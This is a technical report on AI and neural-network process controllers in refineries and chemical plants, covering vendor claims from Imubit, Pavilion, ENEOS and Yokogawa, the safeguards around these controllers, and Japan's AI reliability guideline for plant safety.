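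Imubit's largest published gains come from refineries that it does not name. It estimates that the reformer project gains $6 million to $9 million a year, and it claims $2 million to $4 million a year for each hydrocracker, a unit that cracks heavy oil under high-pressure hydrogen. One hydrocracker gained about $0.40 a barrel after the controller began adjusting its temperatures every ten minutes instead of following a weekly plan. At that margin, $2 million to $4 million a year implies a unit processing about 14,000 to 27,000 barrels a day, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

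Imubit reports that closed-loop control of a group of three distillation towers recovered 2% to 3% more jet fuel "on top of existing APC". This is a better baseline for measuring what the learned controller adds to conventional automation, though some of the towers' controls were only basic loops. Much of the gain may also have come from coordinating the three towers, which a conventional optimizer might have been able to do too.

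### The headline claims

When Imubit launched a new version of its product in September 2024, PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* (2024) reported that the company had more than 90 closed-loop applications, that seven of the ten largest American refiners were customers, and that margins rose by $0.30 to $0.50 a barrel. A refinery processing 100,000 barrels every day of the year would gain about $11 million to $18 million annually at that rate.

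The claims have changed since then:

| Date | Source | Closed-loop applications | Claimed gain per barrel | Yearly value at 100,000 barrels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | PCNE | Over 90 | $0.30–0.50 | $11–18 million |
| July 2026 | Tan | Over 100 | $0.25–0.40 | $9–15 million |
| Late 2026 | Imubit | Over 100 | $0.25 | $9 million |

At the end of 2026, Imubit claimed a gain below the bottom of the 2024 range. It does not explain the change. Refining margins may have fallen, newer projects may have gained less, or the company may have become more cautious. Quoting the 2024 range as a current figure overstates what Imubit now claims.

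The published claims also do not specify whether Imubit's figure is per barrel of crude or per barrel of feed to a particular unit. In a refinery that processes 100,000 barrels of crude a day and sends 30,000 barrels of feed a day to its cracker, a gain of $0.50 per barrel of cracker feed would be worth about $5.5 million a year, or only $0.15 per barrel of crude. If Imubit means crude, a refinery of this size would need several successful projects to reach the 2024 range, such as one like the reformer project and two like the hydrocracker projects.

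The number of applications is higher than the number of refineries, since Big West alone accounts for three. It also leaves out some of what Imubit has installed. Tan's slides list more than 250 deployed applications, of which somewhat over 100 run in closed loop. Most of the others presumably only advise people or support analysis. PTQ attributes the "more than 90 applications" to the refining industry, but Imubit's current count of over 100 also includes chemicals, cement and mining.

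The claim about the ten largest refiners is even vaguer. Imubit usually says that seven of them "trust" the company, which could mean anything from one advisory model to closed-loop controllers at several sites. Some large refiners, Marathon Petroleum, HF Sinclair and Citgo, publicly associated themselves with Imubit by speaking at the 2024 launch, but PCNE's report does not list the units on which they use it.

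In the slides, Tan also calls Imubit's product the only commercial one that applies closed-loop reinforcement learning in production. Yokogawa's controller at Yokkaichi is a counterexample. Imubit's website adds "at scale", which makes the claim easier to defend because Yokogawa has named only two plants.

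## Earlier and rival neural controllers

Neural networks were already helping to run chemical plants in closed loop in the 1990s. Pavilion Technologies, a software company in Austin, Texas, sold a controller called Process Perfecter, in which a neural network predicted how the plant would respond and an optimizer chose the control actions. It was a nonlinear version of the model predictive control that plants had used since the 1970s. Around 1999, Piche, Keeler and colleagues reported in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control* that a Process Perfecter controller had been running on a Chevron polyethylene reactor for two years.

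### A neural model and an optimizer

A linear model is good enough for a plant that stays near one operating point and mainly has to reject disturbances. Chevron's reactor at Cedar Bayou in Texas changed every few days from one grade of plastic to another. The grades differed in melt index, a measure of how easily the molten plastic flows, and the reactor made off-grade plastic during each change. A linear model uses the same gain (the final change in a measurement for each unit of change in an input) everywhere, but some of the reactor's gains varied by a factor of ten or more between operating conditions.

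Engineers could have measured the gains by testing the plant at many operating points, but such tests are expensive. According to Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, the test for a single linear controller could take 5 to 15 days of round-the-clock work, with engineers stepping each input 8 to 15 times. Pavilion's developers thought it impractical to repeat this in several operating regions, so they split the model in two. A neural network, trained on years of plant records, learned only where the measurements would settle for a given set of inputs u:

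y_final = NN(u)

A linear equation described how the plant got there. Engineers usually fitted it to a test at one operating point:

y(t) = −a₁ y(t−1) − a₂ y(t−2) + b₁ u(t−d−1) + b₂ u(t−d−2)

Here d is the delay before an input has any effect. The equation's gain is (b₁ + b₂)/(1 + a₁ + a₂), and the software rescaled b₁ and b₂ to make it match the network's gain.

For a grade change, the software first used the network to find the final input u_f that would produce the new grade. It then took the network's gain at the starting input, K_i, and at the final input, K_f, and interpolated between them:

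K(u) = K_i + (K_f − K_i) × (u − u_i)/(u_f − u_i)

Suppose one more unit of hydrogen raises the melt index by 2 points at the old grade and by 6 at the new one, and the gain rises evenly in between. Two units will then raise the melt index by 8 points. A linear controller that assumes a gain of 2 throughout would calculate that the same change takes four units, and would start by adding too much.

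The optimizer searched for the series of moves with the lowest total cost J, within limits on each input and on how fast it could change:

J = Σ [ (predicted y − target)² + (change in u)² ]

The second term penalizes abrupt moves. The commercial version had thirteen terms, which Piche and colleagues do not list. As in other model predictive control, the controller sent only the first move to the plant, as a setpoint, and then recalculated. Process Perfecter did not use reinforcement learning.

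At Chevron, the controller adjusted seven inputs to control five measurements. Pavilion built the model from knowledge of the process and two years of plant records, without step tests. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that engineers usually distrusted such records because other controllers had been running during collection. But the reactor had made all its grades in those two years, so its records contained many large, deliberate moves. The records from Big West's cracker were much less informative.

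Pavilion reported that the controller halved the variance of the melt index, equivalent to a reduction of about 29% in standard deviation. It also reported that grade changes took half as long on average and unscheduled shutdowns stopped. Pavilion compared the same reactor before and after the controller was installed, but did not give the length of the comparison. Linear and gain-scheduled controllers had only limited success on similar reactors, which suggests that the nonlinear model helped, but Pavilion did not report testing a linear controller on this reactor.

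### Bounding the gains

An error in a gain's sign is much worse than a small error in its size. Suppose a measurement is 4 points too low and each unit of input raises it by 2 points, but a network trained on misleading records predicts that each unit lowers it by 1 point. If the controller makes its whole correction at once and waits for the plant to settle, it cuts the input by 4 units, and the measurement falls by another 8 points. The measurement is now 12 points too low, so the controller cuts the input by another 12 units, which leaves the measurement 36 points too low.

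The usual feedback correction does not prevent this. Most model predictive controllers compare the latest measurement with the prediction and add the difference to all later predictions. This corrects the starting point of the forecast but not the gain, so the controller keeps moving the wrong way until it reaches a limit or an operator intervenes.

Engineers often know from physics or experience what sign a gain must have and roughly how large it can be. Pavilion let them enter upper and lower bounds on it. Its training algorithm used bounds to constrain the network's gains, and users could also bound K_i and K_f in the controller.

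In the example, bounds of 1.5 and 4 would exclude the gain of −1. Any gain within those bounds would at least halve the error at each correction. At 1.5, the controller would add 2.7 units and overshoot by 1.3 points, and at 4 it would add one unit and leave the measurement 2 points low.

The lower bound has to be well above zero. If the network had the right sign but a gain of only 0.5, the controller would add 8 units, and the measurement would rise by 16 points and end up 12 points too high. Very small gains are a particular problem for networks that use S-shaped functions, a common type. Qin and Badgwell explain that the gains of such a network fall towards zero outside its training range, so it predicts that the inputs have almost no effect.

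Pavilion's bounds also let engineers decide how nonlinear the model is. If the two bounds are equal, the gain is constant and the model is linear. Piche and colleagues say this control over the nonlinearity was important for acceptance in many applications, because engineers accustomed to linear controllers could start with narrow bounds and widen them later.

Bounds work less well where the true gain varies a lot. If a gain changes tenfold, as some did at Chevron, its bounds must be at least a factor of ten apart, so the network can stay within them and still be badly wrong about the gain's size. Engineers also have to get the sign of the gain right. In a catalytic cracker, gasoline yield rises with reaction temperature up to a point, then falls as the gasoline itself begins to crack, so a bound that requires a positive gain would be wrong beyond that point.

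Aspen Target, a product of another American supplier, Aspen Technology, added a neural network's output to that of a linear model. The software continuously calculated a confidence index for the network and, when the index was low, gradually switched the network off and relied on the linear model. This avoids the network's worst predictions, but the linear model may also be inaccurate so far from normal operation.

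### How common they were

Qin and Badgwell asked vendors in mid-1999 how many model predictive controllers they had installed. Five companies reported 93 applications with nonlinear models, and two of the five used neural networks:

| Vendor and product | Nonlinear part of the model | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Pavilion Technologies, Process Perfecter | Neural network | 43 |
| Continental Controls, MVC | Polynomial | 36 |
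| Aspen Technology, Aspen Target | Neural network | 6 |
| DOT Products, NOVA-NLC | Physical equations | 5 |
| Adersa, PFC | Physical equations | 3 |

Pavilion's 43 applications included 15 in polymers, 13 in refining, 9 in food processing and 5 in chemicals. Five of Aspen's six were in utilities. The two companies' 49 applications made up about 1% of the more than 4,600 in the survey, nearly all of which used linear models.

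These counts are rough. Vendors decided for themselves what counted as an application, which could have anywhere from one variable to several hundred. Qin and Badgwell left out some suppliers and did not count controllers that plants had built themselves. They also did not report how long each controller stayed in use. Pavilion's own paper gives a figure of over 50, which may include later installations.

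Even if the count is overstated by half, neural networks were choosing setpoints at about two dozen sites by 1999. Engineers installing a model predictive controller usually tested it in simulation, then connected it to the plant to compare its predictions with live measurements before closing the loop. The approach later used at Yokkaichi was similarly cautious.

### ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks

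ENEOS Corporation, the oil company that bought JSR's rubber business, has its own learned controllers at its Kawasaki refinery. It developed them with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. The project began on a butadiene unit but does not involve Yokogawa's algorithm or ENEOS Materials.

The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, gives the clearest account of the method. The Kawasaki model used supervised learning, which means it was trained on past examples with known outcomes, to learn how process data related to later product properties and flows. The system was meant to keep the unit steady with as few alarms as possible, and to maximize an index that converted production and energy efficiency into money. It also had to keep its outputs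 within a safe range and signal when the plant was outside the range of the model's training data.

The same document includes the Yokkaichi project. Under the March 2021 plans, Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning system there would give values to operators, who would decide whether to use them. At Kawasaki, the system's output would go directly to the plant while operators monitored it.

Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021) adds that the system predicts future sensor readings and the required valve operations, using past data supplemented by simulated data. In one example, the system predicted that a product property would exceed its upper limit if nobody acted, and made an adjustment that kept it within range.

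This resembles Pavilion's approach of predicting first and then choosing a move, but the companies have not published how the Kawasaki system chooses its moves or whether its model is a neural network. An optimizer may search for the best moves, or the model may have learned them from operators. An optimizer seems more likely, since a model that only copied operators would have no way to maximize the monetary index.

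The companies have announced three stages:

| Stage | Unit | Sensors | Key factors monitored | Valves adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day trial, announced December 2021 | Butadiene extraction | Not given | 25 | 12 |
| Continuous operation from January 2023 | Butadiene extraction | 363 | 13 | 9 |
| Continuous operation from January 2024 | Crude distillation | 930 | 24 | 13 |

The butadiene controller went into continuous operation about a year after the trial, with three fewer valves and about half as many monitored factors. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) mentions repeated tests in the meantime but does not explain the reduction. The team may have found that a smaller set was enough, or left the harder valves to operators or conventional loops.

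Controlling the crude distillation unit is a larger job. It is the first major unit in a refinery and separates crude oil into fractions such as naphtha, kerosene and diesel. When the refinery switches to a different crude, the proportions of these fractions change, so the temperatures and flows throughout the column have to change too. ENEOS (2024) says that the controller adjusts its 13 valves together to steady the unit when the crude or throughput changes.

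The results are only qualitative. The companies said in 2023 that the butadiene controller was more economical and efficient than manual operation, and in 2024 that the crude controller was more stable and efficient than manual operation, but they gave no percentages or comparison periods. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) includes a chart of a product property staying close to its target, but according to a note, the chart had already appeared in the butadiene announcement. A second chart shows the crude unit during a switch.

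The choice of baseline matters more for the Kawasaki crude unit than it did at Yokkaichi, where conventional control had failed. By 1999, vendors had installed nearly 2,000 linear model predictive controllers in refineries. An improvement over manual operation at Kawasaki does not show that the learned controller is better than a well-maintained conventional one.

ENEOS's undated page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the system as in "regular operation" on both units, which suggests that it has standing authority to control them. The companies also planned to extend it to other ENEOS refineries and eventually sell it to outside customers. But in ENEOS Holdings' February 2026 interview, *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group*, Kawasaki was still the only example of automatic operation. The interview also mentions a plan to introduce AI at nine refineries,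 but for maintenance systems.

### Announcements of autonomous operation

Some announcements describe a proof of concept as "autonomous" without identifying a learned controller that changes valves or setpoints without an operator's approval. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (June 2026) reported a proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell says that its platform makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and that AI agents manage abnormal situations. The article does not specify which decisions took effect without an operator's approval or whether the agents had learned to make them. Borouge still planned further work to demonstrate the technology's potential.

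### The "world first" claims

The companies behind these projects have made several claims to be first, with different qualifications and different research behind them:

| Announced | What the companies said was first | Who did the research |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | ENEOS and Preferred Networks: AI-enabled autonomous operation of an actual petrochemical plant, in Japan | ENEOS |
| March 2022 | Yokogawa and JSR: using "AI to Autonomously Control a Chemical Plant for 35 Consecutive Days" | Yokogawa |
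| March 2023 | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials: "reinforcement learning AI being formally adopted for direct control of a plant" | IoT Analytics, a market-research firm |
| May 2024 | ENEOS and Preferred Networks: continuous, AI-based autonomous operation of a crude distillation unit | Globe-ing, a consulting firm |

The 2022 headline is too broad if "AI" includes neural networks and "control" includes changing setpoints. By then, Chevron's controller had run for two years, about 20 times as long as the 35 days at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa's footnote avoids this objection by limiting the claim to AI that directly changes the manipulated variable.

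The Kawasaki trial is harder to exclude. Less than two months before the Yokkaichi run began, ENEOS and Preferred Networks announced that their AI had autonomously adjusted 12 valves on a petrochemical unit for two days. Yokogawa's footnote would still hold if the AI sent setpoints to PID loops, which then moved the valves. If the AI sent valve openings directly, the trial was an earlier case of what the footnote describes, and Yokogawa could claim only the longer run or the first use of reinforcement learning. The companies' releases leave this unclear. Both possibilities are consistent with the narrower claim that Yokkaichi was the first publicly reported case of a reinforcement-learning controller moving a chemical plant's valves in closed loop for several weeks.

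The 2023 claim is more precise because it specifies reinforcement learning, which excludes Process Perfecter, Aspen Target and the supervised system at Kawasaki. Imubit is the most serious rival because it also uses reinforcement learning and had reported closed-loop results by 2022. Its controllers write setpoints, so the 2023 claim holds if "direct control" means moving the valves, but the announcement does not define the term.

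The research for this claim also came from outside the two companies. According to Yokogawa, IoT Analytics searched publicly available sources in March 2023, but such a search cannot find a controller that a plant has kept private. The controller in the claim also runs only two valves on one column, which is much less than "a plant". The claim is therefore best read as describing the first publicly known formal adoption of a reinforcement-learning controller that moves valves itself.

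Yokogawa's later publicity has used both narrower and broader wording. Its customer story calls ENEOS Materials the first company to achieve long-term autonomous control with "this autonomous control AI", a much weaker claim because it compares ENEOS Materials only with other users of Yokogawa's own product. Yokogawa's marketing page *Discover the World's First Proven Use of Reinforcement Learning AI* claims the first successful use of reinforcement learning in "real-world industrial plant operations". This wording drops the limits to formal adoption and direct control, so Imubit's earlier work could contradict it. The page also calls the customer simply "ENEOS", so readers could confuse this work with the Kawasaki project.

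The 2024 claim about crude distillation depends almost entirely on the words "AI-based", since conventional software had been adjusting refinery units automatically for decades. Pavilion's 13 refining applications may include a counterexample. Piche and colleagues mention a catalytic cracker, but the survey does not list the other refinery units. If one of them was a crude distillation unit, it would probably have been an earlier case. ENEOS attributes the claim to Globe-ing but does not describe how the firm checked it.

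In the 2026 Honeywell announcement, Borouge's chief operating officer, Hasan Karam, described the Ruwais project as "the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the butadiene controllers at Kawasaki and Yokkaichi started years earlier. Karam may have meant the first AI system to take over the work of a whole control room, but a proof of concept would not establish that either.

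## The safeguards that vendors and plants describe

The learned controllers described so far work inside layers of protection, most of which the plants already had. The table shows which layers the companies or official documents describe for each deployment. A dash means the accounts cited here do not mention the safeguard, though the plant may still have it.

| Safeguard | Yokkaichi | Kawasaki | Imubit's refineries | Fadhili |
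|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the controller's output | Planned in 2021 | Planned in 2021 | Described | – |
| Warning outside the training range | – | Planned in 2021 | – | – |
| Control through the existing DCS | Described | – | Described | Described |
| Switch-off by operators | Described | – | Described | – |
| Planned responses to AI faults | Described | – | – | – |
| Interlocks | Described | Planned in 2021 | – | Unspecified "safety functions" |
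| Separate safety equipment | Described | Safety valves | – | Unspecified "safety functions" |

Yokkaichi has the fullest description. Fadhili has the thinnest, although a mistake there could be far more dangerous.

### Limits on the output

The simplest safeguard is a limiter between the controller and the plant. If the controller asks for an opening u_AI, the plant receives:

u_sent = min( u_max, max( u_min, u_AI ) )

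With a permitted range of 30% to 60%, a request for 72% becomes 60%. A further rule can restrict the size of each move:

|u_sent(t) − u_sent(t−1)| ≤ Δ_max

The March 2021 case summary from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes lists a limited output range for both Yokkaichi and Kawasaki. Imubit also describes limits for its controller. Unlike a penalty in the reward, a limiter still applies when exceeding the limit would be profitable.

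A limiter stops a faulty sensor or a software error from throwing a valve fully open. It doesn't stop a bad series of permitted moves. Suppose the steam valve on a column may be anywhere from 30% to 60% open and may move by up to 5 points every 15 minutes. The bottom product may contain at most 1.0% of the lighter substance. With the valve held at 45% it contains 0.8%, and each point of closing eventually adds 0.04 points. The column responds slowly, covering half the remaining distance to its final value every 15 minutes. A controller whose reward puts too much weight on saving steam closes the valve twice, then reopens it when the purity suffers:

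| 15-minute period | Steam valve | Impurity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 0.80% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.90% |
| 2 | 35% | 1.05% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.03% |
| 4 | 45% | 0.91% |

The column makes off-specification product for about 24 minutes, although every opening and move is within the limits. Raising the lower limit to 40% would prevent this, but the plant may need 35% when there is less feed to heat, and a fixed limit has to allow for all normal conditions. Engineers could make the limit depend on the feed rate, but they would then need a model of the column to set it.

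Separate limits on two valves have another weakness. Opening either the waste-heat valve or the steam valve alone to 60% may be safe, but opening both to 60% may supply too much heat. A limit on the total heat would prevent this, though the Yokkaichi accounts do not mention one.

### Warnings outside the training range

At Kawasaki, the system was also meant to indicate when the plant had entered "an unknown field", the summary's term for conditions outside the model's training range. The developers required the rate of the more dangerous error, reporting new conditions as familiar, to stay below a certain level, which the summary does not give. If the plant spent 50 hours a year in unfamiliar conditions and the system missed 10% of them, the AI would act for five of those hours without a warning.

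Checking each measurement separately can miss unfamiliar combinations. A feed rate of 110 tonnes an hour and a steam flow of 8 tonnes may both be common in the records but never have occurred together. A better check measures how far the whole set of readings lies from the training data. A kernel method like FKDPP already calculates such similarities, so it could provide a warning without much extra computation, but Yokogawa has not said that its controller does this.

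Even a perfect warning of this kind would miss some faults. Fouling can change how the column responds to steam, and therefore the correct move, while the readings still look familiar. The model may also have learned a false relation from familiar data, such as the link between cooling and compressor load described earlier.

The plant also needs a rule for what happens after the warning. Aspen Target, for example, gradually fell back on its linear model. The Kawasaki summary does not say whether the AI hands over control, holds its last output or keeps adjusting the plant while an operator decides what to do.

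### The DCS, the off switch and AI faults

Yokogawa's equipment list for the 35-day run at Yokkaichi includes Exaopc, an interface package that connects other software to plant data. The AI probably ran on a separate computer and sent its valve openings through this interface to the DCS, which then moved the valves. This arrangement keeps the plant's existing alarms and interlocks in force and lets operators take back control of the valves without installing anything new.

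Yokogawa lists "same safety as conventional systems" among FKDPP's benefits, partly because the AI can connect directly to an existing DCS. That claim is too broad, because the connection puts the AI's moves behind the same interlocks as an operator's but does not make them equally good. If a 55% valve opening is permitted, the DCS will carry it out even if it is wrong.

Operators at Yokkaichi and at Imubit's customers can switch the controller off. A refinery then still has its APC and PID loops, but at Yokkaichi someone has to set the two valves by hand. Either way, a person has to notice the problem and feel free to act, and some operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask first. HSE's one-in-ten figure for operator error suggests a limit to how far plants can rely on an off switch.

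Yokogawa says that before the 35-day run, the companies planned how to respond to faults in the AI itself and set up a system for dealing with malfunctions. It does not list the faults they considered or what staff were to do about each.

Process control systems commonly use a watchdog. The AI computer regularly sends the DCS a changing number, and if the number stops changing, the DCS disconnects the AI, holds the valves and raises an alarm. Fast detection matters because the level in a vessel can keep changing while the valves are held. Suppose the AI crashes when the level is at 55% and rising by one point a minute, and an interlock shuts off the feed at 85%, 30 minutes later. A watchdog that reacts within a minute leaves operators at least 29 minutes to respond. If the first sign of trouble is a high-level alarm at 75%, they have only 10 minutes.

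A watchdog detects when the AI computer crashes, but not when its output is wrong. If a level gauge sticks at 50%, the computer keeps sending its signal to the watchdog while the AI acts on a reading that no longer matches the actual level. Detecting this fault requires comparing the reading with another measurement, such as a second gauge or the balance between feed and products.

### Interlocks and the safety instrumented system

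Interlocks respond to the condition of the plant, so they work even if nobody realizes the AI is at fault. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement describes an interlock as a mechanism that prevents equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold. Other interlocks stop equipment that is already running. For the 35-day run, the companies relied on the plant's existing interlocks and on a DCS that works with emergency shutdown devices and fire protection systems. The plan for Kawasaki shows interlocks and safety valves that the AI does not control.

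These systems guard against fire, explosion, toxic release and damaged equipment. They would not have acted in the steam-valve example, because the level, pressure and temperature could all have stayed normal while the product went off specification. They also do not detect waste. A controller that uses one unnecessary tonne of steam an hour, at $30 a tonne, costs the plant about $263,000 a year without bringing any measurement near a trip point.

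Engineers can automate some safeguards for product quality. For example, if an analyser measures the product continuously, fixed logic can divert it to a holding tank whenever the impurity exceeds 1.0%. If a plant relies on laboratory samples instead, the logic would often act on old results. Shutting down the column is usually the wrong response to impure product, because it would cost more than purifying half an hour's product again.

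Interlocks and safety instrumented systems can also fail. Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1, the lowest, to 4. According to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), a SIL 1 function that acts only rarely has an average probability of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 each time the plant needs it. The frequency of accidents therefore also depends on the controller:

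accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a high-level shutdown fails one time in 20. The column then overfills about once in 200 years if operators let the level reach the trip point once in ten years, but about once in 40 years if a learned controller lets it happen once in two years. A plant can check whether its interlocks act more often under the controller by counting how often they act before and after it is installed. The accounts of Yokkaichi, Kawasaki, Fadhili and Imubit's refineries do not include such a count.

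### The Japanese guideline

Japan has official guidance specifically for machine learning in petroleum and chemical plants. Three ministries published it in November 2020 and revised it in March 2021, and people from Yokogawa and JSR helped draft it. One plant owner told the drafters that it would entrust only non-critical equipment to AI until someone had properly assessed AI's reliability.

The guideline is voluntary. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency sent the revision to local governments as advice (消防庁, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について*, 2021). Plants must still obey every existing safety law.

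The Liaison Council divides reliability into three kinds of quality. Quality in use is what the whole system must achieve for the people who rely on it. For an AI that optimizes operation, one example is never causing conditions that exceed the equipment's safe specifications. External quality is what the AI component must do to make this possible, such as keeping its outputs within a safe range. Internal quality covers how engineers build and maintain the component. Its eight parts deal with the data, the model and the software.

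Some of the internal-quality advice applies directly to reinforcement learning. Engineers should fully verify a simulator before using its data, and should check that the data include disturbances such as weather. They also have to test the controller before it goes into operation, even if they intend it to keep learning afterwards. The guideline recommends limiting the AI's output both for safety and because pursuing an optimum right up to the limit can make the plant less stable.

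The strictness of the requirements depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and on whether a person stands in between. A simplified version of the guideline's table is:

| Worst harm from a wrong output | Output goes straight to the plant | A person confirms the AI's decision | The AI only informs a person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
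| Injury that needs medical attention, or at least ¥10 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | Level 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than ¥10 million | Full assessment | Level 0.2 | Level 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | Level 0 | Level 0 | Level 0 |

A higher level brings stricter requirements for data, testing and maintenance. A full assessment determines the SIL that the plant's safety functions need and how much of the safety work, if any, falls to the AI. The guideline limits an AI component to SIL 1. If the assessment assigns it a higher SIL, the engineers have to redesign the system, for instance by adding protection that does not depend on the AI.

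Under this table, the requirements can be much stricter for closed-loop control than for advice. An AI that could cause ¥5 million of damage is at level 0.1 if it only informs operators, but needs a full assessment if it moves the valves itself.

The plant can reduce the requirements in two ways. If independent safety systems rule out injury and direct damage, the AI drops to level 0. This is probably the easiest way to justify closed-loop control on a well-protected column. A separate mechanism that corrects or blocks the AI's output can lower the level by one step, but only if it runs all the time and its design follows from a SIL assessment. A limit typed into the DCS might not qualify.

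"Direct damage" means costs such as repairs, cleaning and emergency response. Under the guideline, the plant usually decides whether to also count lost production and profits, so a controller can be at level 0 for safety and still lose the plant a lot of money. Separate performance levels cover productivity, and the plant and vendor agree on the targets.

### The link to hazard studies

Most plants have already studied what could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team works through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow rose or fell or the temperature rose. The first change listed in *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a summary from the fire agency FDMA, is to clarify how the AI assessment relates to such studies.

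The revised guideline lets a plant reuse its results. A new SIL assessment may be unnecessary if the HAZOP found no dangerous scenarios, if the AI cannot start or spread those it did find, or if a sufficiently reliable automatic shutdown covers them. The plant must still check the AI against the table.

This is sensible if the old study's assumptions still hold. Suppose a HAZOP team judged it very unlikely that both heating valves would open fully, because it would take two separate operator errors. If one AI controls both valves, a single software fault could open both. The consequences would be the same, but the team's estimate of their likelihood would no longer apply.

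The guideline also has two gaps that matter for newer systems. It does not cover cyberattacks in detail, on the grounds that they are not specific to machine learning, and it assesses each AI individually, with no special provision for cases where one AI's output becomes another's input. The agents at Fadhili affect each other at least through the shared amine, so testing them one at a time could miss the interference described earlier. The guideline does not apply in Saudi Arabia, but an engineer who used its method at Fadhili would also have to test the agents together.

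### The two worked cases

Two of the seven practical examples published with the March 2021 revision are about optimizing operation. Only one of the seven, ENEOS and Preferred Networks' system at Kawasaki, sends its output directly to the plant.

For risk avoidance, the Kawasaki team required the limited output range and the warning about unfamiliar conditions. It applied the highest performance level to its monetary index of production and energy efficiency. The Liaison Council's English summary describes the requirements but omits the numerical thresholds and the safety level, though the full records may include them.

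The Yokkaichi case covers only the advisory system planned at the time, whose suggested values an operator could accept or reject. The companies planned to train it on simulator data and test it on the past year's data from the real column. JSR later reported testing it on two years of records, so the test was apparently more thorough than planned.

One of the Yokkaichi requirements is hard to interpret. To ensure stable output under various conditions, the companies wanted to keep "the prediction accuracy of operating parameters" above a certain level. Engineers can check a model's prediction of tomorrow's purity by measuring it tomorrow, but they have no record of the correct valve opening to compare with the one a reinforcement-learning policy chooses. The companies may have meant agreement with what skilled operators did, but a controller that is supposed to use less steam than the operators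 must sometimes choose differently.

The assessment dates from ten months before the AI took over the valves, so it does not cover the authority the controller has had since 2022. That change moved the controller from the most lenient column of the guideline's table to the strictest. JSR evaluated the system's safety before the closed-loop run, and its engineers may have redone the assessment internally, but neither company appears to have published a later one under the guideline.

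The guideline covers this situation by advising plants to consider in advance how the required level would rise if they later reduced or removed the human check, and to note this in the assessment record. Its general template for operation optimizers nevertheless has a person make the final decision. In slides on the guideline, METI and its partners likewise said that AI would mainly support human judgement for the time being. The Kawasaki example is a more useful precedent for closed-loop control, but it used supervised learning, so Japan's published examples include no reinforcement-learning controller with direct control of a plant.

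### Separation, change and drift

Some duties apply to any control system, learned or not. Both IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, and HSE's guidance treat control and safety as separate layers. The guideline's method for setting safety levels corresponds to part of the risk assessment in IEC 61511, but the Liaison Council warns that following the guideline is not the same as conforming to the standard.

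As far as Yokogawa describes it, the arrangement at Yokkaichi fits the principle of separation, because the AI works through the DCS and the emergency shutdown equipment can act regardless of what the AI does. Yokogawa's newer DCS runs FKDPP on the same controller as the PID loops. This need not weaken the safety instrumented system, which should be separate, but a fault in that controller could disable both the AI and the PID loops it falls back on unless a backup takes over.

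Management of change means formally reviewing how an alteration would affect safety before making it. The guideline requires this review even after a plant has shown that an AI is reliable, because the AI may affect other equipment and procedures. With a learned controller, the question of review arises both when the plant around it changes and when engineers change the model.

The guideline recommends updating an operation optimizer whenever the equipment or operating procedures change. Yokogawa, however, advertised that the Yokkaichi model could continue after modifications without retraining. Keeping the old model is reasonable if tests show that it still works, and retraining would introduce a new risk. But the plant needs to run those tests before the old model resumes control.

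Under the guideline, an updated system goes back through testing and acceptance. Quality-assurance staff assess it, and safety and operating staff review the results. Reviewers should compare how the old and new versions behave in rare conditions as well as on average, because a version that saves 3% more steam may do so by running closer to flooding.

A plant can also change without anyone intending it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies from seven countries, lists drift in process models as a significant risk. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The declining gains on Big West's cracker are an example, though the team could identify the cause. Slow fouling or a gradually failing sensor would be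 harder to spot.

CISA and its partners also warn about bypasses of safety processes. A controller running close to a limit could trip an interlock so often that staff disable the interlock to keep production going. This could happen even if the controller never sends a forbidden command.

Guidance on managing drift has developed since the Japanese plant guideline appeared. That guideline builds on a general one from 2020 by AIST, a Japanese national research institute. The third edition of the general guideline, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), has separate sections on monitoring, methods for detecting drift, and retraining. It is voluntary, so a plant breaks no rule by using an older version or none.

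### What companies rarely publish

The published descriptions show that safeguards exist but rarely show how well they would work. None of the accounts of the four deployments gives the actual limits on the controller's output. These limits matter because a range of 0% to 100% would prevent no mistakes, while a range of 44% to 46% would prevent most mistakes but also most of the benefit. The share of time the controller spends at a limit would also be useful, because values chosen by engineers partly determine the output of a controller that is often at its limits.

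The companies also do not publish how quickly they can detect a fault. For Yokkaichi, the important times are how long the DCS waits before it disconnects an AI that has stopped responding, and how long the column can run with both valves held before an interlock acts. Unless the second is comfortably longer than the first plus an operator's response time, the interlock may act before the operator can take manual control.

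Imubit says that operators can narrow the controller's limits, but it does not say who may widen them, which is the riskier change. A profitable controller will often run the process at a limit, and whoever is responsible for its profits has a reason to relax that limit. A plant can reduce this conflict of interest by requiring approval from someone responsible for safety to widen a limit and by recording every change.

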